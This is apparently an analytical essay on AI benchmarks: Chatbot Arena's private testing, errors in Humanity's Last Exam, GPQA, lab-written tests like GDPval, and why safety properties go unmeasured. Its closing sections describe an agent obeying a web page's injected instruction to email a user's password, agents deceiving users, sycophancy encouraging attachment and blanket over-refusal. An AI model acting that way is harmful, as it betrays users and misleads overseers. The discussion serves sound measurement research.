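Chatbot Arena began as a student project at Berkeley in 2023 and lived on grants and donations at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from paired contests. On the scale that Chatbot Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

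P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their scores. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 100 points means about 64 percent.

The main criticism of the site came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to it, and they disclosed this. The team analysed records of two million of its contests, which covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing in private, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous entrants.

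*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper found none from academic labs. A developer could test many variants and publish only its preferred variant's score. According to the abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, and it took second place.

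Choosing the best of many scores inflates a ranking even when the variants are equally good and every vote is genuine. Suppose a company submits five copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Because each copy faces different visitors, the measured scores are 1,188, 1,195, 1,200, 1,203 and 1,214. The company publishes only the 1,214. A competitor submits a slightly better model, whose true score is 1,206, just once, gets 1,205 and ranks lower.

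If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from taking the best of N identical copies is σ times a number that grows slowly with N. Singh and colleagues' own entries had error margins of roughly 20 points, which implies a σ of about 10.

| Copies tested | Expected gain in units of σ | Gain if σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
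| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the company that now runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That number came from a simulation, and LMArena says the critics chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair, and Singh and colleagues' paper also gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

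LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The best of 50 identical copies should gain about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. If 27,000 more votes arrive after release and count equally, the gain falls to a tenth of that. It is therefore largest in the first days after a launch, when journalists write about the ranking.

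LMArena also replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the critics' argument that a company can pick whichever copy scores higher by chance. Willison had a similar complaint about LMArena's first public reply, which emphasised that the site publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He thought it ignored the problem that companies could choose that model by its score and leave the other scores unpublished.

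When the variants really differ, LMArena has a better defence, which is that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works only to the extent that visitors' votes measure quality. A variant that flatters people or writes long, cheerful answers might win votes without being more useful.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data. In their experiment, increasing the share of this data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

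LMArena and its critics also disagree less than they appear to about the share of open models. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9 percent, separately from models with downloadable weights, at 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent. LMArena, which accused them of putting the share at 8.8 percent, gives a figure of 40.9 percent.

The evidence of favouritism is mixed. LMArena says that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that few developers knew they could do this, since Cohere learned of the practice only after asking about something else. LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models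 in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

The financial conflict of interest developed later. LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and started selling evaluations to labs and other businesses that September. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment arm was one of the two lead investors, so the university where the project began now has a stake in the company's profits. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among LMArena's customers. Buyers also receive samples of the feedback data, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

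The company, by then called Arena, announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use, so this income does not recur automatically. That makes the conflict of interest stronger, because a lab that is unhappy with Arena can buy less. However, the private tests that Singh and colleagues criticised took place before the paid service existed, and there is no public evidence that any lab has bought a better rank.

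Meta's case is closer to misconduct. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Branford and Kraft cite this as an admission of manipulation. If LeCun's account is right, Meta misled readers who assumed that one model had earned all the scores, without needing to pay a benchmark creator.

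### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had different reasons to make *Humanity's Last Exam*. The Center depends mainly on donations and wants the public to know how capable AI is becoming. Scale sells training data, including material written by experts, so an exam that shows where models lack expert knowledge also advertises its product. This gave Scale a commercial interest in making the test hard, but no obvious reason to favour one lab over another.

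The first version of the paper, in January 2025, disclosed Scale's role. The organisers published most of the questions and kept others private to check whether models had memorised the public ones. One of the organisers holding the private questions did business with the companies whose models took the exam.

In June 2025, Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts the implied value of the whole company at $29 billion. By the time *Nature* published the exam, a frontier lab owned part of one of the exam's two organisers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the other organiser, advises Elon Musk's xAI, also a frontier lab, for a symbolic salary of one dollar.

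Meta can't have used its stake to influence the original questions, because the exam was already public when Meta invested. The stake matters more for later decisions, such as who can read the private questions and who decides on corrections. No public evidence suggests that Meta or xAI received private questions or special treatment. On present evidence, this conflict of interest arose after the exam was published and is weaker than the one created by OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath.

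### Labs compared with donors and governments

Donors and governments also pay for benchmarks to get something they want, as DARPA did with speech recognition. In some ways DARPA had more power over researchers than OpenAI gained by paying for FrontierMath, because DARPA could stop funding a team that did badly, while OpenAI had no control over its competitors' budgets.

But DARPA did not enter a system of its own in the speech contests, and none of the teams could see the final test data in advance. Friedman, a donor who paid for FrontierMath's pilot, had no frontier model to enter either. OpenAI, by contrast, competed on a test that it had paid for and owned, and it could read most of the answers.

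Donors influence benchmarks less visibly, by choosing which subjects to fund. A foundation that worries about dangerous AI will fund different tests than one that cares about schools, and a nonprofit that depends on a few donors may learn to propose what they like. Donor money, like a lab's money, can skew which benchmarks exist, but it is less likely to distort the comparison between two companies' models.

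Public or philanthropic funders could pay for more of this work while labs continue to contribute. Labs can still report errors in benchmarks they don't own, and they can pay into a common fund without seeing the answers. But they would get less for their money. OpenAI bought a private supply of difficult problems as well as a public score, and it might have paid less, or nothing, for the score alone.

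## How labs select, relabel and write their own benchmarks

A lab can influence what a benchmark score means to the public without paying the benchmark's creator. It chooses which results to show in an announcement and which heading to put above them, and it can write its own benchmark if no outside one suits its purposes.

Baack and colleagues found that over the course of 2025, labs' announcements featured mathematics, programming and general knowledge less often, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, more often. All 12 of the highlighted benchmarks for "strategic planning" came out that same year. Labs were starting to sell agents and creators were starting to publish tests for them, so we can't tell from these figures whether labs or creators moved first.

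### One test, several names

LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its creators call it a test of coding. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7 percent of the announcements that featured it in 2025 presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it as evidence of skill at agent tasks. Alibaba listed it under instruction following, "post-training" or "text". xAI first called it a coding test and later put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

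Some of these labels are reasonable. Competition programming does take reasoning, and "text" may only separate the test from others that use images. xAI's second label is harder to defend, because LiveCodeBench checks whether programs work and does not measure what a model costs to run. A customer who compares the "reasoning" scores in two announcements may be comparing results on programming problems with results on chemistry questions.

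Benchmark creators have made relabelling easier by not saying exactly what their tests measure, which lets labs claim that a test measures whatever they want to advertise. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind the five most popular tests of general knowledge, at least one of which appeared in 74.5 percent of announcements. All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. The creators of MMLU-Pro, for example, added six plausible wrong answers to each of MMLU's questions and included more college-level problems that supposedly need "deliberate reasoning", but they don't explain that term.

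### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) was explicitly intended for research on "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Labs used it for something else. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, quotes GPQA's creators as hoping that its difficult questions would make scalable oversight experiments realistic.

An experiment of this kind needs questions that the supervisor cannot answer but someone else can, so that the researchers know the correct answers. A physicist might read an AI system's answer to a chemistry question, perhaps with a second system arguing against it, and decide which answer to accept. The researchers then compare that decision with the answer chemists have confirmed. The questions had to be "Google-proof" because the experiment wouldn't test supervision if the physicist could find the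 answer with a search engine.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the main figures for GPQA, a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after adjusting for mistakes found later. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

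Researchers can measure an oversight method by how much of the gap between 34 and 65 percent it closes. If help from an AI system raised the non-experts to 55 percent, the method would have closed 21 of the 31 points, or about two thirds.

GPQA includes a harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. It contains only questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. This filter removes many questions with doubtful answers. It also makes those experts' accuracy on Diamond 100 percent by construction, so it can't serve as a human baseline.

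GPQA was created for studying how to supervise AI, but labs came to use it as a measure of scientific ability. It suited them because the questions were hard, a program could mark the answers, and the paper gave a human score to beat. GPT-4 answered only 39 percent correctly when the benchmark came out. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it announced that the model had exceeded the accuracy of people with doctorates on GPQA's physics, biology and chemistry problems. By 2025, GPQA Diamond was the benchmark Western developers favoured most.

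The benchmark is a respectable but narrow measure of science. Chemistry makes up 47 percent of the questions and physics 43 percent, and none of them requires a model to design an experiment or notice that a result is wrong. A high score shows that a model can answer questions most people cannot check, but not whether an oversight method would catch its errors, which the original experiments were meant to find out. It therefore doesn't support the suggestion by Baack and colleagues that a high-scoring model is dangerous, with abilities that have outpaced human oversight.

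Rising scores also make GPQA less useful for those experiments. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a non-expert can do very well by trusting it, so researchers learn little about supervision unless they make the model argue for wrong answers. By the usual measures, GPQA's authors are among the most successful academic benchmark creators of recent years. But they wanted to study how people could tell whether a model's answers were true, and labs used the benchmark to compete on how well their models answered the questions.

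### Wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and found that about 29 percent (±3.7 points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

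Two of the exam's own rules help to explain the errors. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes, as Phan and colleagues explain in an appendix. And the organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. A model will usually "fail" a question whose official answer is mistaken, so this filter lets bad questions through while it removes good ones. If a share b of the submitted questions has a wrong answer, and models solve a share p of the sound ones, the share of wrong answers after filtering is

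b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p))

With b = 0.10 and p = 0.60, this comes to 0.10 / 0.46, or about 22 percent. The filter more than doubles the error rate, and only careful checking afterwards can lower it.

Phan and colleagues disputed the size of the problem. They had several specialists review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18 percent. When they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, the rate rose to 25 percent, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Some answers depended on an old paper that only one reviewer knew. Still, even 18 percent is high for a test on which labs advertise gains of a few points.

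FutureHouse's figure covers only part of the exam. Biology, medicine and chemistry account for about 18 percent of the questions, so an error rate of 29 percent in those subjects would affect roughly 5 percent of the total.

The other subjects have problems too. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. The revisions repaired ambiguous wording and faulty explanations as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong official answers.

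The change in scores is a better guide to the damage. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average from the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If those questions produced the entire gain, they made up roughly a quarter of the questions compared.

All of Zhai's team worked at Alibaba, several of them in the group that builds its Qwen models, so a lab was revising a benchmark used to test its own models. The team used models' answers to help find errors, which could bias the revised version towards answers that current models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, and the team published the revised questions with records of the changes, so rivals can check for favouritism.

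Labs kept citing the exam in 2025 despite this criticism. Baack and colleagues point out that more than 60 percent of its mentions in that year's announcements came after FutureHouse published its review, and they conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity. The timing shows only that labs didn't use the exam less after the review, which appeared with slightly less than half of the exam's first year remaining. New benchmarks normally gain users as they become known, so the share might have been higher without the review. A lab that had already advertised a score on the exam had a reason to keep using it despite the errors, because its next score could then be compared with the earlier one.

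### Tests that labs write themselves

Developers made or helped make 36 of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data, then used them to evaluate their own models. Ten of these were OpenAI's. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8 percent) came out in 2025, compared with 28.1 percent of all 231. Developers therefore made or helped make about 29 percent of the 2025 benchmarks and about 10 percent of the older ones.

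Baack and colleagues take this as a rising trend, and it may be, but data from a single year can't establish one. Labs might always have written many tests and dropped them after a year or so, in which case the surviving older benchmarks would come mostly from outsiders. A count of announcements from 2023 or 2024 would show whether there is a trend.

Labs have reasonable arguments for writing their own tests. Academic benchmarks saturate quickly, their questions leak into training data (OpenAI's reason for giving up SWE-bench Verified), and many resemble exams more than work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by people who worked at OpenAI, makes the last argument at length. It contrasts its benchmark with academic-style tests that emphasise difficult reasoning, and cites MMLU, GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* as examples.

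GDPval takes its name from gross domestic product. Its designers picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. From each sector they took the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer, 44 in all. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet from a folder of files. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

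Other experts then compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional and chose the better one. They could reward layout and style as well as correctness. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied. A model that won 35 of 100 comparisons and tied 12 would score 47 percent on GDPval, but 41 percent on a benchmark that counted each tie as half a win.

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first with 47.6 percent. It did best on appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on accuracy. GDPval is hard to dismiss as rigged, since OpenAI published a ranking that put a rival first. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, though. An experienced grader might have guessed which model had done the work, because Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

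A lab can benefit from its own benchmark even when another lab's model scores higher. OpenAI's GDPval directs attention to well-paid office work, a market OpenAI wants, and the results encourage readers to think of models as substitutes for professionals. The tasks leave out much of what makes such work difficult. Each comes with complete instructions and allows one attempt, and none requires a phone call to a client or knowledge of how a particular office does things. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and report that models do worse when given less context.

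OpenAI also keeps control in less obvious ways. It published 220 of the tasks and kept the other 1,100, so it has a large supply of expert work that other labs cannot see. Human grading requires nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, and each comparison takes more than an hour. Grading one model could therefore take about 2,000 hours of experts' time, which few outsiders can pay for. OpenAI therefore offers a free automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent. That is good for an automated judge, but anyone who uses it relies on an OpenAI model to judge whose work is better.

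HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, instead scores models on 5,000 conversations about health, using a rubric, or list of marking criteria, that physicians wrote for each one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to develop the benchmark. If a user describes chest pain, a rubric might award points for advice to call an ambulance and deduct them for a long list of harmless explanations. This rewards a model for asking about missing details and recognising emergencies, which a multiple-choice medical exam can't do.

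HealthBench reports that average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, and models remained unreliable in emergencies. An announcement that showed only the average would leave out these weaknesses. HealthBench measures them, which suggests that a lab can write a test that exposes weaknesses in its own product.

Rivals have adopted some of these benchmarks and ignored others. In Baack and colleagues' rankings, OpenAI's SimpleQA is sixth among Chinese developers and eighth among Western ones, so it has become a shared standard. OpenAI's MMMLU is eighth in the West but forty-fifth in China. Neither HealthBench nor GDPval is among the fifteen most popular benchmarks of 2025, although GDPval came out too late in the year to have much chance. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had beaten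 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a version of GDPval. A separate company, Artificial Analysis, had run that version using its own software and GDPval's public tasks.

Observers outside the labs remain wary of benchmarks that labs write themselves. When two OpenAI researchers posted GeneBench-Pro, a genomics benchmark, in June 2026, the newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)* covered it under the heading "OpenAI grades its own homework". The complaint is fair when only one lab runs the test, but weaker when the tasks are public and competitors can score themselves, as Anthropic did with GDPval. Saturation, leaks and unrealistic tasks are good reasons to write better tests, but they don't explain why a company should write the tests used to evaluate its own models.

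### Evaluators between creators and labs

Artificial Analysis is one of a growing number of organisations that test models but don't train frontier models themselves. It runs a selection of benchmarks on each new model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI created FrontierMath and also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale.

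These organisations take some choices away from the labs. A lab that reports its own score can pick the settings and leave out tests it did badly on, while an evaluator applies the same selection to every lab. Lambert thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

Evaluators that publish indexes also take some influence from benchmark creators. When they drop a university's benchmark from an index or give it less weight, the benchmark matters less to every lab that cares about the index, and its creators have no say in the decision. Labs keep some leverage over evaluators, because an evaluator that wants to publish on launch day needs early access to the model, which the lab can refuse. No study has yet measured whether labs change their research to suit an index, so the evaluators' power over priorities is plausible but unproven.

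Cognition, which sells AI programming tools, has a more direct interest in the results. In October 2026 it launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a model's change to a software project on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. SWE-bench accepts any repair that passes hidden tests, even one too clumsy for anyone to want in their software. Less than two weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that the model had scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode, the highest in its comparison.

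This quick adoption shows that a company can now get labs to use its benchmark, as the Princeton group did with SWE-bench, and perhaps faster. Cognition knows what customers of programming tools complain about, which helps it design a realistic test. It also has reasons to favour the kind of programming its own products do.

### A discipline objects

The organisers of school mathematics contests never complained publicly about labs using their exams, and they lose little by it because they write new problems every year. Research mathematicians have more to lose, since labs have started to use famous unsolved problems to demonstrate ability, and each problem can serve that purpose only once.

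On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration arguing that AI companies' push to use major open problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve such problems. The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Terence Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

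Their argument resembles Goodhart's law. Mathematicians valued famous problems because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas. Others would then study the solution, give talks about it and simplify it until students could learn it from textbooks. Solved problems were therefore a proxy for understanding. If a company produces solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems rises but understanding may not.

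The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or properly credited earlier work. They worry about students too, because supervisors often suggest a problem to train a young mathematician, and the problem no longer serves that purpose if a machine solves it first.

Labs chose mathematics for reasons that have little to do with what interests mathematicians. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanical theorem proving is a key to reasoning in general. Famous problems also appeal to labs because a solution makes headlines and nobody can accuse a model of having memorised it.

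Tao's signature carried particular weight. Howlett recalls in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In the week of the declaration, Tao wrote of an "infamous advertisement" and of companies racing to build powerful systems regardless of their value to society, and other prominent mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics.

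Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) presents the case against the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person could absorb. He sees machine proofs as additional material to build on. He compares the loss of prestige to that of finding longitude at sea, a once-celebrated scientific challenge that satellites have made trivial without anyone regretting it.

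The comparison is weaker than it looks. Navigators wanted to know their location, which satellites provide. The medallists say mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and they don't get that understanding from a proof no one has studied. Nguyen's better argument is that people can interpret machine proofs afterwards and choose the ones worth understanding. That will depend on whether anyone has the time and gets credit for it.

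M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most but finds the declaration naive. Doğan writes that companies have commercial goals and that nobody had any particular reason to expect them to share mathematicians' goals. Universities judge young researchers by their publication lists and journals compete for results, so the profession taught everyone to count solved problems. Doğan thinks the medallists wasted a chance to press for change in their own institutions.

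More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but the medallists can do little more than collect signatures. Nobody owns an open problem, so a lab can work on one without permission. Mathematicians could change what they reward, as Doğan suggests, and give more credit for explaining a proof than for announcing it first. But labs would still have reason to chase the next famous problem, since the investors and customers they want to impress are mostly not mathematicians.

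## Whether safety properties are neglected because they lack benchmarks

Labs compete over mathematics partly because people can check whether a proof is right. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot gradually makes its users lonelier, or whether an AI agent has misled the person it works for. Some researchers suspect that labs neglect such safety properties for this reason. The argument runs as follows:

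1. Labs put more work into a property if it has a public score.
2. Some safety properties are hard to score in a way that suits a leaderboard.
3. So labs put less work into those properties than they would if good benchmarks existed.

Lotfi and colleagues hold a version of this view. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who describes machine learning as a huge search that focuses on goals where hill-climbing works and ignores the others.

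If frontier labs neglect a safety property because it lacks a benchmark, a university group could get them to work on it by inventing a good test. But if labs neglect it because their customers don't care about it, the test would probably go largely unused, as many benchmarks do.

### Work without a public score

In the economic model of Haupt and colleagues, a lab does no work on a task that has no weight in the published score. This follows from their assumption that the lab cares only about the score. Real labs have other reasons to make a model safe, such as lawsuits, regulation, customers who might leave and employees with convictions of their own. One can add these reasons to the model as a second payoff, uₖ, for effort on property k. The lab then maximises

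Σ (vₖ + uₖ)aₖ − ½ Σ cₖaₖ²

where vₖ is again the weight in public scores, aₖ the effort and cₖ its cost. The lab's best choice is aₖ = (vₖ + uₖ)/cₖ. Suppose programming has v = 4 and u = 4, resisting prompt injection has v = 0 and u = 4, and c is 1 for both. The lab puts 8 units of effort into programming and 4 into prompt injection. A public benchmark with a weight of 2 would raise the 4 to 6. Effort would fall to zero only if the lab had no reason at all to care about prompt injection apart from the score.

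Labs plausibly work harder on what has a public score, but that doesn't mean they ignore everything else. Lotfi and colleagues themselves list signs of growing attention to safety. Leading labs have set up teams for alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), several governments have founded AI safety institutes, and major conferences have given awards to safety papers. Labs fund those teams although no popular leaderboard ranks their results, so they do some safety work without a public score, though this doesn't show whether they do enough.

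European law gives labs another reason to consider risks that existing benchmarks barely cover. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice deals with "systemic" risks from general-purpose models, and labs that follow it have to consider some risks with little benchmark coverage. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public tool that sorts benchmark results by these risks. The paper cites an earlier project, Bench-2-CoP, which matched the questions in existing benchmarks to the code and found substantial gaps.

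### What suits a leaderboard

A property suits a leaderboard if graders can check the answers, the result can be given as one number, current models leave room for improvement, and the test is cheap enough to run on every new model. It also helps if buyers care about the result and the creator can publish the test without doing harm. Programming does well on all six criteria.

Some researchers want future benchmarks to follow economic demand more closely. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) calls for tests based on the tasks of real occupations, designed by people who know the work. It also proposes measuring the kinds of errors a system makes and how much human oversight it needs. If benchmark creators followed all of this advice, some safety properties could become part of commercial tests, but if they followed only the part about economic value,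 properties that no employer pays for would be even more neglected.

The table applies the six conditions to six safety properties. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Property | Checkable answer | One number | Room to improve | Low cost | Appeal to buyers | Safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Mostly | Partly | Yes, under attack | Yes | Mixed | Partly |
| Resisting prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong | Partly |
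| Honesty | For facts | Partly | Yes | For facts | Strong | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Sometimes | Partly | Probably | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Deception by agents | Seldom | No | Unknown | No | Some | Partly |
| Slow effects on users | No | No | Unknown | No | Weak | Yes |

**Refusing harmful requests** is fairly easy to score, because a person or another model can read an answer and judge whether it would help a criminal. But a model that refused everything would get full marks, so a fair test must also count refusals of harmless requests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several frontier models get good safety ratings in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse when people used jailbreaks.

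**Resistance to prompt injection** is even easier to judge. If a web page contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger, the log records whether the agent did it. Realistic tests cost more because they need simulated mailboxes and websites. They also need attackers who keep inventing new tricks, because a model can learn to resist every attack in a published collection and still fall for a new one.

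Honesty is easy to score only where it overlaps with factual accuracy. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Suppose each right answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 20, scores 20. If it guesses at those 20 and gets 5 right, its score drops to 10. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates between 22 and 94 percent across 26 models, so even the best of them has room to improve. But the score can't show whether a model would mislead someone on purpose, because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake and a dishonest model can still get facts right.

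**Sycophancy** means telling users what they want to hear. A test can have a user object to a correct answer and record whether the model gives in. But there is no answer key for how much praise a mediocre poem deserves. INTIMA, a benchmark described by Stanford HAI, gives models 368 prompts of the kind people write to a chatbot companion. It classifies replies by whether they encourage emotional attachment, for example by agreeing when they shouldn't, or keep some distance. Models from several developers encouraged attachment more often than they kept their distance. Somebody still has to decide how many such replies are too many, and users who enjoy the attachment may disagree with the benchmark's creators.

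Lotfi and colleagues make this point about safety in general. Whether a system is aligned or safe depends on standards that people have to work out among themselves and have not agreed on, whereas whether a photograph shows a bird is a fact about the photograph. After decades of experience, researchers have some confidence that better capability scores go with real progress, but they have no comparable evidence for safety scores. Lotfi and colleagues worry that researchers will settle on today's measures too early and stop looking for better ones, though they don't claim that safety is impossible to measure. If researchers do settle too early, a new benchmark could make neglect worse by drawing work towards whichever version of a property was scored first.

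**Deception by agents** is harder to test, because the grader has to establish both what the agent had found out and what it told the user. It may also be rare. If an agent deceives its user in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of containing no cases. A creator would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At that rate, a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day would still have about 100 deceptions a day.

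Slow effects on users are the worst fit for a leaderboard. Suppose that talking to a chatbot for six months raised the share of lonely users from 20 to 22 percent. A trial would need about 6,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase at the usual level of statistical significance. The lab might have replaced the model by the time the trial ended.

Researchers can study existing conversations instead. Stanford HAI describes an analysis that identified six kinds of harm, including harassment and encouragement of self-harm, in more than 35,000 excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion app. But this kind of study can only be done after people have used the product, so a lab can't include the results in a launch announcement. Stanford HAI adds that most AI safety frameworks do not cover harms that develop from a continuing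 relationship with a chatbot.

Even a well-made safety test supports a weaker claim than a capability test. Solving a hard problem once shows that a model can do it, but refusing 1,000 harmful requests doesn't show that it will refuse the next one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) therefore asks creators to name the risks they left out and to acknowledge that passing does not guarantee safety against them. It also recommends comparing failure rates in the test with those in everyday use. Creators who follow this advice will describe their results more accurately, but their scores will be harder to advertise.

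Deception and slow effects are therefore hard to score, and sycophancy is hard to score in some respects. Refusals, prompt injection and factual accuracy are much easier. If labs neglected safety properties mainly because they fit leaderboards poorly, we would expect labs to publicise these easier properties fairly often.

### What labs report

Baack and colleagues point out that none of the 231 benchmarks in labs' 2025 announcements addressed safety or bias. They note that none tested resistance to prompt injection or how a model portrays race and gender. A test of prompt injection would have had clear right answers and obvious commercial importance, since several labs had begun to sell agents that read web pages and emails written by other people.

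The finding is limited because the count excluded system cards and included only benchmarks named in announcements. It would miss a general paragraph about safety or a chart of an unnamed internal test. A lab could have run hundreds of safety tests without advertising any of them.

The finding also depends on what counts as safety. Baack and colleagues classify SimpleQA, one of the year's most popular benchmarks, as a test of factuality. Stanford HAI counts it as a test of "responsible AI", a broad term that also covers fairness, privacy and security. Under the broader definition, labs did advertise one safety property, factuality, which customers want.

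Stanford HAI counted the benchmark results that developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a model's answers are to someone who has jailbroken it.

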